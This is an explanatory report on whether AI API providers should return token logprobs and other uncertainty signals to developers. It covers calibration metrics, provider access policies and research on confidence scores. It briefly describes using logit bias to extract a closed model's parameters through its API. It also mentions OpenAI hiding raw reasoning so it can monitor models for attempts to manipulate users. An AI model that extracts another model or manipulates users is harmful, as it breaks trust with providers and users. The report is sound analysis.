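# Should AI model providers give API customers internal uncertainty signals?

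## What are internal uncertainty signals, and what would developers use them for?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other providers sell access to such models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text and get text back. Their main models are closed-weight, meaning the provider does not publish the parameters, so customers who build products on them (developers) see only what the API returns.

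An internal uncertainty signal is a number the provider can compute from the model's workings that may indicate how far to trust an answer. The simplest example is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Only some providers return these probabilities on request. The question is whether providers should return them, and whether they should also return scores read from deeper inside the model.

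### From logits to logprobs

At each step the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw number that may be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Taking exponentials makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The provider's software then draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so every probability is conditional on the prompt and all the tokens already written.

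A logprob is the natural logarithm of such a probability. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a logprob is never positive. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and −0.69 means about one half. Developers usually receive top-k logprobs, which are the logprobs of the k most probable tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, allows k to go up to 20 and includes a sample reply to the greeting "Hello!" with k set to 2. Four of its nine positions look like this, with the logprobs converted back to probabilities:

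| Position | Token written | Logprob | Probability | Runner-up | Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hello | −0.317 | 0.728 | Hi | −1.319 | 0.267 |
| 2 | ! | −0.024 | 0.976 | there | −3.788 | 0.023 |
| 4 | can | −0.016 | 0.984 | may | −4.161 | 0.016 |
| 6 | assist | −0.046 | 0.955 | help | −3.109 | 0.045 |

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about what is true. The least certain choice in the reply is between "Hello" and "Hi", neither of which can be true or false.

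### Why 0.68 and 0.88 are not the chance of being right

The API returns one number per token, so a developer who wants a score for the whole answer has to combine them. OpenAI's tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) describes two ways to do this. The first is to add up the logprobs and take the exponential, which is the same as multiplying the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 would score 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684. The second is to average the logprobs. The exponential of that average is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which for the same answer is the cube root of 0.684, or 0.88. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean as its confidence score for an answer.

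The product is the probability that a reply begins with exactly these three tokens. If the software draws tokens straight from the softmax probabilities, and a developer sends the same prompt a thousand times, about 684 of the replies should begin with them. Some of the other 316 may give the same answer in other words. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which split the probability of one meaning among three strings. The product can therefore be far lower than the chance that the answer is correct. It can also be far higher, because a model that has learned a common misconception may produce it 684 times in a thousand and be wrong every time. The product also shrinks as a reply gets longer, whatever the content. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and a hundred give 0.006.

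The geometric mean removes most of the effect of length, but it is not the probability of any event. It describes a typical token, so it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one doubtful date at 0.20, the geometric mean is still 0.91.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026) state in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that nothing the model computes while generating an answer is the probability that the whole answer is correct. In a demonstration in OpenAI's tutorial, the model received an article about Ada Lovelace and had to output only "True" or "False", according to whether the article held enough information to answer a question. For two questions that the article covered only in part, it returned "False" for one with a probability of 99.14% and "True" for the other with 99.59%. OpenAI concludes that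 such probabilities measure the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is right.

To interpret a score of 0.88, someone has to grade answers that score about 0.88. If 70% of them are correct, then an answer with that score has about a 70% chance of being correct, for this model and this kind of question.

### Where a signal can come from

Token probabilities are one source, and the final step of the computation produces them anyway. Hidden states are another. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at a given layer of the model, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts from it whether an answer is correct. The usual probe is a single formula,

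$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from training on graded answers, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Alves and Vermeersch fitted one to a small open model whose hidden state has 2,304 entries. The probe therefore had 2,305 parameters, and once they had collected the hidden states, fitting it took less than two minutes on ordinary processors. The labour lies in the grading.

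Everything else comes from outside, in the sense that ordinary text output is enough:

- Verbalised confidence is a number that the model writes out when the prompt asks how sure it is.
- Agreement between repeated samples is the share of replies that give the most common answer, so seven matching replies out of ten yield 0.7. It multiplies the cost by the number of samples, and for free text the developer must first group replies that mean the same thing.
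- A second model can act as judge and score the first one's answer. Alves and Vermeersch also trained classifiers that read only the text of the question, the context and the answer.

Lin and colleagues sort methods of estimating uncertainty in much the same way, by whether they need text alone, token probabilities or hidden states. Any developer using a closed-weight model can use the first group, but the other two are available only if the provider computes the numbers and returns them. "Internal" here refers to those two groups.

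One method combines asking the model with reading an internal signal. A developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". This requires logprobs, because without them the developer sees only the model's one-word reply.

### What makes a score good

A score has calibration when its values match outcomes: of the answers scored 0.8, about 80% are correct. Researchers usually measure the failure to match with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by score and take the average gap between the share correct in each bin and the mean score in it:

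$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on how many bins they choose and where the edges fall. The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

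Discrimination is a separate property: how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The common measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.0. Developers ultimately care about coverage, which is the share of answers the product accepts without human review when the threshold is high enough for those answers to reach a target accuracy.

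These properties come apart easily. Here are three invented scores for the same ten answers, of which eight are correct:

| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1–5 (correct) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Answers 6–8 (correct) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answers 9–10 (incorrect) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.146 | 0.12 |
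| ROC-AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy | 0% | 80% | 50% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, but it doesn't help identify the two wrong answers. Score B is badly calibrated but perfectly separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. Score C has the best Brier score of the three, despite having lower coverage than B, because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

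A developer with graded answers can easily repair B by fitting a curve that maps 0.6 to nearly 1 and 0.3 to nearly 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged. No such curve can help A, because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the probe that Alves and Vermeersch tested cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 but did not change its ROC-AUC. They also found a case close to Score A. When their small model stated its confidence along with each answer, the ECE was only 0.07, among the lowest in the comparison. But the stated scores took just eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, the ROC-AUC was 0.57, and no threshold brought the accepted answers up to 90% accuracy.

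So an uncalibrated signal is still worth having if it helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the developer has graded answers from the same kind of traffic to calibrate it against. A developer without graded answers has to use the signal as the provider supplies it.

### What developers do with the numbers

The most common use is sending doubtful answers to a person. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google tutorial, offers two rules for a model that assigns labels. Developers can accept a label only if its probability passes a threshold such as 90%, or flag it if the gap between the top two logprobs is too small. In the tutorial's example, the model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant "Neutral" with a probability of 0.98 (a logprob of −0.0214), which would pass the 90% test. The runner-up gets less than 0.01.

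Developers can use the same threshold to choose between models. Together AI, a company that hosts models for developers, suggests running a cheap model first and repeating the request on a larger one when the probability is low. In the company's email-sorting example, the category chosen for a clear email has a probability of about 0.99, while the probability for ambiguous emails often falls between 0.5 and 0.7.

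Developers also use models to grade outputs, and token probabilities can make those grades more precise. A model that rates summaries from 1 to 5 tends to give the same few whole numbers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the standard remedy, G-Eval, which averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "5", the grade is 4.4.

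Invented facts are harder to detect because the error may be a single name in a long and otherwise sound text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that flag fabricated names, dates and citations as the model generates text. They score each name or date by its most suspicious token, because averaging across all its tokens would dilute the signal.

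The case for using token probabilities is strongest for labels and ratings, because the answer is usually one token from a fixed list and the probability is not split among many wordings of the same answer. Together AI itself advises against relying on them for open-ended text, where a model can give a wrong answer high probability.

Non-engineers may use these signals too. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows token probabilities to domain experts and compliance officers, who may have to vouch for a system without being able to program.

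### Whose interests are at stake

Developers want a signal that separates good answers from bad and that will still be available next year. Hsiao found that access to logprobs differs between providers and between successive models from the same provider, and that a threshold tuned on one model does not carry over to another, because a score of 0.7 does not mean the same thing for both.

End users rarely see these numbers, but they benefit if the developer uses them to hold back a doubtful dosage or citation. They are worse off if someone skips a check because a score looks precise.

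Providers need little extra computation to offer token probabilities, because the model already calculates them to generate text. A probe takes more work to set up, mainly because it has to be trained on graded answers, but it takes little computation to run. Better signals might also increase sales, since customers who can catch errors can automate more work. But every extra number reveals information about the model that the text alone does not, and customers may treat a confidence score as a guarantee.

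Competitors want that extra information because they can use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it the other's abilities, or for model extraction, which means recovering a closed model's parameters or design details from its responses. The provider cannot easily give developers this information while withholding it from competitors, because both are paying customers and the same logprobs that a developer uses to send doubtful answers to a reviewer can go into a rival's training data.

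## Which providers return token probabilities, and what reasons have they given?

OpenAI returns token probabilities from its recent models only when the model answers without reasoning first. Google offered them but later withdrew them. Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. OpenAI's developer guides and a reply on Google's forum describe these limits but give no reason for them.

### OpenAI before the reasoning models

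OpenAI opened its first commercial API in 2020 with GPT-3. A developer sent the start of a text, the model continued it, and the API could return the log probability (logprob) of each token, along with those of up to five alternatives. In March 2023 OpenAI added a second interface, Chat Completions, which takes a list of messages and returns the next one. It offered GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 only through this interface, which had no option for logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company added the option on 15 December 2023.

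In March 2024 the returned logprobs stopped reflecting logit bias, a number that developers can add to a chosen token's logit before the softmax to steer the model. A bias of −100 in effect bans the token. Before the change, banning the first token in the three-token example above, with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, would have produced new probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 for the other two. A developer could therefore get logprobs for more and more of the vocabulary by repeatedly banning the most probable tokens.

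Around 4 March 2024, users of OpenAI's forum noticed that tokens banned with logit bias still appeared in the list of top token probabilities, which now ran to 20 alternatives instead of 5. In the thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one user linked the change to a paper on using logit bias to extract part of a closed model through its API. OpenAI's two changelog entries for that month don't mention the change. Ordinary developers lost little, since they can delete an unwanted token from the list and rescale the rest, and 20 alternatives are plenty for a label or a rating from 1 to 5.

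### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out long reasoning, usually hidden from the customer, before it answers. OpenAI released its first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and its API did not return logprobs for them. This had little effect on developers for almost a year, because GPT-4o and then GPT-4.1, which do not reason first, still returned logprobs for 20 alternative tokens. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, was also a reasoning model, so the restriction now applied to OpenAI's main product.

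Logprobs became partly available again with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Developers found that they could get them by setting reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes before answering, to its lowest value, "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the API accepts requests for logprobs at "none" and returns an error at any other setting. "None" was the default for both models, so the restriction did not affect developers who had not changed the setting. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, defaults to "medium".

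OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps the rule that models can return logprobs only with reasoning set to "none". The two strongest models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, no longer have that setting, so they can't return logprobs. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still have it. A developer who wants token probabilities from this generation therefore has to use a less capable model with its reasoning switched off, and may get worse answers as a result.

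It is less clear how many alternatives the GPT-5 models return. Hsiao gives a maximum of 5 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's general reference page allows up to 20, and its GPT-5.4 guide gives no number. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested the API in March 2026 reported getting up to 5 from GPT-5.1, but a server error from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when they asked for more than one. A later post in the thread reports that GPT-5.4 returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini failed on the same request. The API probably had a limit of 5 when Hsiao ran the experiments, and that limit may have been temporary.

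### Google's Gemini models

Google sells Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, and through the Gemini API, which is simpler to set up. Access to logprobs has differed between the two. Developers working with Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models complained in *Get logprobs at output token level* that several models rejected requests for logprobs. One developer got them to work but reached a daily limit on such requests after three calls.

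In July 2025 Google officially introduced token probabilities on Vertex AI, with 1 to 20 alternatives for each token. Dong, who announced the feature for Google, told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Around 24 October, requests for these probabilities from Gemini 2.5 models began to fail on the Gemini API. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, developers said they had seen no announcement of the change, and one found that the same request still worked through Vertex AI.

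Gemini 3 Pro followed in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Hsiao's table shows no logprobs for either, but preview versions of both returned them for a while. The user who posted *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been receiving them until the day of the post, when the API began returning a message that the models did not support them. A second user confirmed the cut-off and added that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. The Gemini 2.5 interruption seems to have been temporary, because J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs while the newer models did not.

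J_Kvt asked Google whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a deliberate decision, and whether the feature would return. In August 2026, someone who was apparently a Google representative replied that this was "currently WAI" (working as intended) and that Google no longer returns logprobs for 3.X models. They didn't explain why, or say whether the feature would return or what Google would do for Gemini 4. Another developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API had no fields for logprobs.

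### Access by model

The table combines Hsiao's findings with OpenAI's documentation and the developers' reports. "Reasoning off" means a reasoning effort of "none".

| Model | Released | Token probabilities | Most alternatives per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Yes | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | March 2023 | From December 2023 | 5, then 20 from March 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | 20 |
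| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | No | |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | With reasoning off | 5 in a developer's test |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | With reasoning off | 5 according to Hsiao |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | With reasoning off | 5 according to Hsiao, 20 in a developer's test |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | 2026 | With reasoning off | Not stated |
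| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | No | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes, with interruptions | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | In preview, then withdrawn | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | In preview, then withdrawn | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2026 | No | |
| All Claude models | | Never | |

Some smaller providers have also offered logprobs. In 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, had a setting for them in their chat APIs.

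### What developers say they lost

The complaints come mostly from people who used logprobs as confidence scores. One team used them to judge how far to trust answers in a retrieval-augmented system, where the model answers from documents that the software has looked up. The team had to drop them when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and it asked in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* whether anyone had another method. OpenAI launched the Responses API, its successor to Chat Completions, in March 2025 without logprobs. A developer wrote in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that they would like to try the new API but needed logprobs for their work. OpenAI added them later.

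Even where a model officially supports the feature, it has failed in ways that are hard to diagnose. In January 2026, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported such a failure in *GPT-5.1/5.2*. GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for all nine tokens of a short greeting, but when the developer turned on structured outputs, an option that forces the reply into a fixed format, the request succeeded with an empty list of logprobs. GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. The fault affects classification, the use for which token probabilities are best suited, because a developer who wants one label from a fixed list will naturally use structured outputs. Google's example with the restaurant remark combined the two features in this way.

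The API has one parameter that sets the number of alternatives and another that requests logprobs. In the March 2026 tests, developers who sent only the first got an apparently successful reply without logprobs. Those who sent both and asked for two or more alternatives from GPT-5.2 got an error message saying they could retry. Software that followed this advice would have kept repeating a request that could not succeed. One tester argued that the API should either refuse such requests with a clear message or accept them at every permitted value.

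One developer, who had used Gemini's logprobs for almost a year on several projects, called access "very, very inconsistent". After each interruption, developers have to change their code and also grade answers again to set a new threshold, because the old one doesn't work for a new signal. The October cut-off came without notice, so developers could not do this in advance.

These forum posts establish that some developers had built on logprobs and that the feature broke without warning at both companies. Because the posts come from people who had run into trouble, they cannot show how many customers use logprobs or how much the loss harmed their products.

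Withholding logprobs also limits research. Hsiao wanted to compare logprobs with verbalised confidence on the leading models from several providers, but could do so only for four OpenAI models because Claude and the newest Gemini models returned no logprobs. When a provider withholds a model's logprobs, nobody outside the provider can measure how useful they would be.

### What could explain the restrictions

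Both of OpenAI's guides list logprobs with temperature and top_p, two settings that control how the software draws tokens from the probabilities. The API accepts none of the three when reasoning is on. This suggests that OpenAI generally restricts how customers can configure reasoning models, perhaps for a technical reason. The GPT-5.4 guide recommends alternatives to these settings, such as adjusting the reasoning effort or the length of the answer, but none of them gives a confidence score.

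DeepSeek's practice fits the technical explanation. When the Chinese company released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, its API rejected requests for logprobs from R1 but accepted them for its ordinary chat model. DeepSeek can hardly have been trying to keep R1's probabilities secret. Its API returned the full reasoning text, and it had published R1's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could run the model and compute the probabilities.

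A technical obstacle cannot be the whole explanation, though. Google returned logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, and for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so it evidently could provide them and chose to stop. At OpenAI, a GPT-5 variant called gpt-5-chat did not return logprobs even though it did not reason, according to a reply in the thread about GPT-5.

Providers may also want to keep information from competitors. The change to logit bias fits this motive well, since it closed a route to the rest of the distribution while giving ordinary users a longer list of token probabilities. Google's daily limit fits too, because a competitor needs many responses, although a company short of computing capacity might set the same limit. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.4 fits less well, because the model returns logprobs with reasoning off, which a company concerned only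 with secrecy would be unlikely to allow. However, answers produced without reasoning may be less worth copying.

Providers may also have considered whether token probabilities from reasoning models are useful. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer in its hidden text before it writes the final one, so the probabilities of the answer tokens may mostly reflect how reliably it copies its own conclusion. A provider could reasonably decide that these numbers would mislead customers. Neither company makes this argument in the guides or the forum reply. Hsiao notes that Claude has never returned logprobs but does not mention a reason from Anthropic.

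### Two precedents

OpenAI did give reasons for hiding the reasoning text itself. When it announced o1 in September 2024, it said it wanted to be able to monitor the model's reasoning, for example for signs that the model was trying to manipulate the user. This requires the text to reflect what the model is actually working out, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to make its reasoning presentable. It also did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained in this way. It cited user experience and competitive advantage as well, acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages, and offered a model-written summary instead.

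Only some of the reasons for withholding a model's raw reasoning apply to logprobs. A list of probabilities for the final answer contains no reasoning text that might embarrass the provider or upset a user, and returning it would not require changing how the model reasons. The competitive concern does apply, because a rival could train on the probabilities much as it could train on the reasoning. There is also precedent for a compromise, since customers who cannot have the raw reasoning still get something derived from it.

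The second precedent is older and supports giving customers these signals. Cloud companies have long sold machine-learning services that attach a confidence value to each result. Google's Cloud Speech-to-Text can return a number between 0 and 1 with a transcript. Amazon Textract, which reads scanned documents, gives a confidence for each word it recognises, and Amazon Rekognition gives one for each object it identifies in an image. Customers set thresholds on these values much as developers do on logprobs, and the thresholds for Rekognition's face-matching scores later became the subject of a public dispute.

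Providers therefore have no general objection to giving customers confidence values. But the older services return one number for each word or object, not the model's 20 most probable alternatives at every step, so a competitor learns much less from them. The customer also gets a score for the item they care about, such as a word on a form, without having to calculate it from token probabilities.

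OpenAI still does this in some cases. In 2025 it let developers request logprobs from its speech transcription models so that they could judge how reliable a transcript was. On 4 June 2026, according to its changelog, OpenAI added moderation scores to both Chat Completions and the Responses API. Developers can now get a moderation model's scores for the prompt and the generated text in the same response as the text itself. These scores concern harmful content, not factual errors, but they show that OpenAI can attach a classifier's score to an answer without returning token probabilities.

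## Does a token probability show whether an answer is correct?

A token probability can indicate whether an answer is correct, but much less reliably than it appears to. It can differ from the probability that the answer is correct because of other ways to word the same answer, post-training, reasoning before the answer, or the way the API reports the numbers.

### Likely wording and true claims

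Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model has four possible replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.35 |
| Canberra | 0.30 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 |

The most probable reply is wrong, but the other three are correct and their probabilities add up to 0.65, so the model would name Canberra in about two thirds of its replies. A developer who looked only at the probability of "The capital is Canberra" would give a correct answer a score of 0.15. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) calls this problem "surface form competition". Even "Paris" and "PARIS" split the probability between them, because they are different tokens.

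Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different phrasings accounts for differences in wording, but the total can still be high for a false answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) examines whether models repeat their mistakes when the prompt changes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, most errors persisted across prompts. On Med-HALT, a medical test, many more of the errors were random, which suggests that the models were guessing. A model that is guessing usually spreads probability over several answers, but a model repeating a well-learned misconception usually does not.

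### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of addition into a method. They drew ten answers to each question and used a language model to check whether each pair of answers implied each other. Answers that did went into the same group. They then added up the probabilities within each group and calculated the entropy, a standard measure of spread, across the groups:

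$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning, and $s$ is a single answer. In the Australian example, the entropy is 1.34 if all four replies count separately and 0.65 if the three Canberra replies form one group. If the model always answered Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, however many ways it phrased the answer.

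Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average ROC-AUC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. A simpler version, which counts the answers that share a meaning instead of adding their probabilities, worked about as well and needs no logprobs.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and warned that it would miss errors the model repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama 3 model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations (false or invented statements) on a question-answering test.

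*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven datasets. Among questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% for ambiguous questions to 99% for paragraph-length financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in all these cases. The grouping method probably contributed to the 99% result, because it used a numerical measure of similarity that rates two summaries as almost the same even when they differ in one number. When the team used the similarity scores directly instead of sorting answers into groups, the ROC-AUC for GPT-5.4's summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75.

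Token probabilities detected some errors that semantic entropy missed. When all sampled answers agreed, hallucinated answers typically had more token-level uncertainty than non-hallucinated ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had less uncertainty than the median non-hallucinated answer. Neither signal helps when a model repeats the same error with high probability.

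### What post-training does to the numbers

A base model, which has not yet gone through post-training, is often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The reason lies in how it learns. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which case it faces. If it gives A a probability of $q$, its average loss in text prediction is

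$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the true frequency. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, instead rewards the model for being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The model does best by always choosing A, and its probability no longer reflects the 40% chance of being wrong.

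OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's calibration error was higher after post-training than before. Müller, Popovič and colleagues say in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) that the report did not analyse how the probability scores themselves had shifted. They analysed this shift in up to 20 open-weight models on four multiple-choice tests. Many of the post-trained models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one answer label for almost every question, so the score hardly varied between questions.

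In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for free-text answers. In more than 650 evaluations, they drew 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and one trained further on example replies were better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between replies. This fits the theory, because training on example replies uses the same loss as text prediction.

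Scores that have collapsed in this way can still separate good answers from bad ones if their order is informative. For example, a threshold can be set between 0.999 and 0.99999, even though the two look the same on a calibration plot. Müller and colleagues argue that recalibration cannot fix collapsed scores, which is true if their order has also been lost. Some of the order seems to remain in commercial models, since Pawar and colleagues got a ROC-AUC of up to 0.81 from GPT-5.4's token probabilities.

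### Fine-tuning by developers

Developers often fine-tune a model on their own examples, which can change its scores again. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained small Qwen3 models on 500 examples. For the smallest model, training on the correct labels cut the calibration error on a common-sense test from 0.30 to 0.07 and raised accuracy from 67% to 69%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 74% but only cut the calibration error to 0.24. The two results are not quite comparable, because the model trained on labels answered immediately while the other reasoned first.

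Fine-tuning has a much less predictable effect on confidence scores for longer outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and twelve confidence scores. After fine-tuning, the scores became worse in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The study describes this as a change in calibration, but it measures how well a score ranks outputs by quality, which is discrimination. Fitting a new curve to the scores therefore would not fix the ones that became worse.

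The average token probability also tended to rise during training, whether or not the outputs improved. In one example, a model first answered correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. The models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters, so the exact proportions may not hold for commercial models. But developers who fine-tune a model need to grade a new set of answers before relying on its scores.

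### After the model has reasoned

Yaldiz and colleagues also tested whether a reasoning model's final answer just repeats the conclusion of its reasoning. Using Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, they sampled 64 replies to each question and recorded the probability of the token that gave the final decision. Whether the decision was right or wrong, this probability was above 0.99 in about 95% to 99.9% of replies, depending on the model and test.

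They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to the opposite label. The model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final probability therefore measured how clearly the preceding text pointed to a label, even when that text was about a different question.

Some reasoning models may not behave this way. Müller and colleagues found the same collapse in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, but not in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. The reasoning of those last two models covered several options, and they kept some probability on each. The two studies got different results for Qwen3. They used different prompts and questions, and it is not clear which difference matters.

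*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares models that answer questions about images with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the calibration of answer probabilities worse in most settings. For one model on a visual mathematics test, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between repeated samples in all 16 comparisons. Of three scores, answer probability was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, while agreement was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 with it.

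This makes sense if the uncertainty is about which conclusion the reasoning will reach. One reply contains only one conclusion, so a developer has to repeat the request to see whether the model would reach others. The level of agreement among replies isn't always well calibrated either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when only a modest share of the replies gave it.

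OpenAI's models return logprobs only when reasoning is off. Logprobs for a final answer given after reasoning would be less useful than they might seem, since the probabilities would often be close to 1, but without them developers have no internal signal for those answers.

A provider could improve the signal through training. Yaldiz and colleagues changed reinforcement learning so that, after a wrong decision, training pushed the probabilities of the possible labels closer together. On a science test not used in training, the largest model's calibration error fell from 0.049 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.018, and accuracy rose slightly. On the common-sense test, the error fell from 0.148 to 0.106, but accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. Developers who use a closed-weight model depend on the provider to make such a change.

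### How the API can distort the numbers

Structured outputs can make an unlikely answer look likely. The software blocks every token that would break the required format and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a support system must label each message "billing" or "technical", and a customer writes about something else. The model might give "billing" a probability of 0.06, "technical" 0.02, and the other 0.92 to words such as "neither". After blocking and rescaling, "billing" has a probability of 0.75. This means only that "billing" was three times as likely as "technical", and it hides the evidence that neither label fits. An "other" label would give the model a valid option for such messages. Developers also need to know whether the API reports probabilities from before or after blocking and rescaling.

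An API that returns only the top few tokens may also leave out some of the tokens that express the same answer, and some scoring methods need all of them. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) scores a one-word verdict by taking the difference between the total probability of all the tokens that mean "true" and the total for all those that mean "false".

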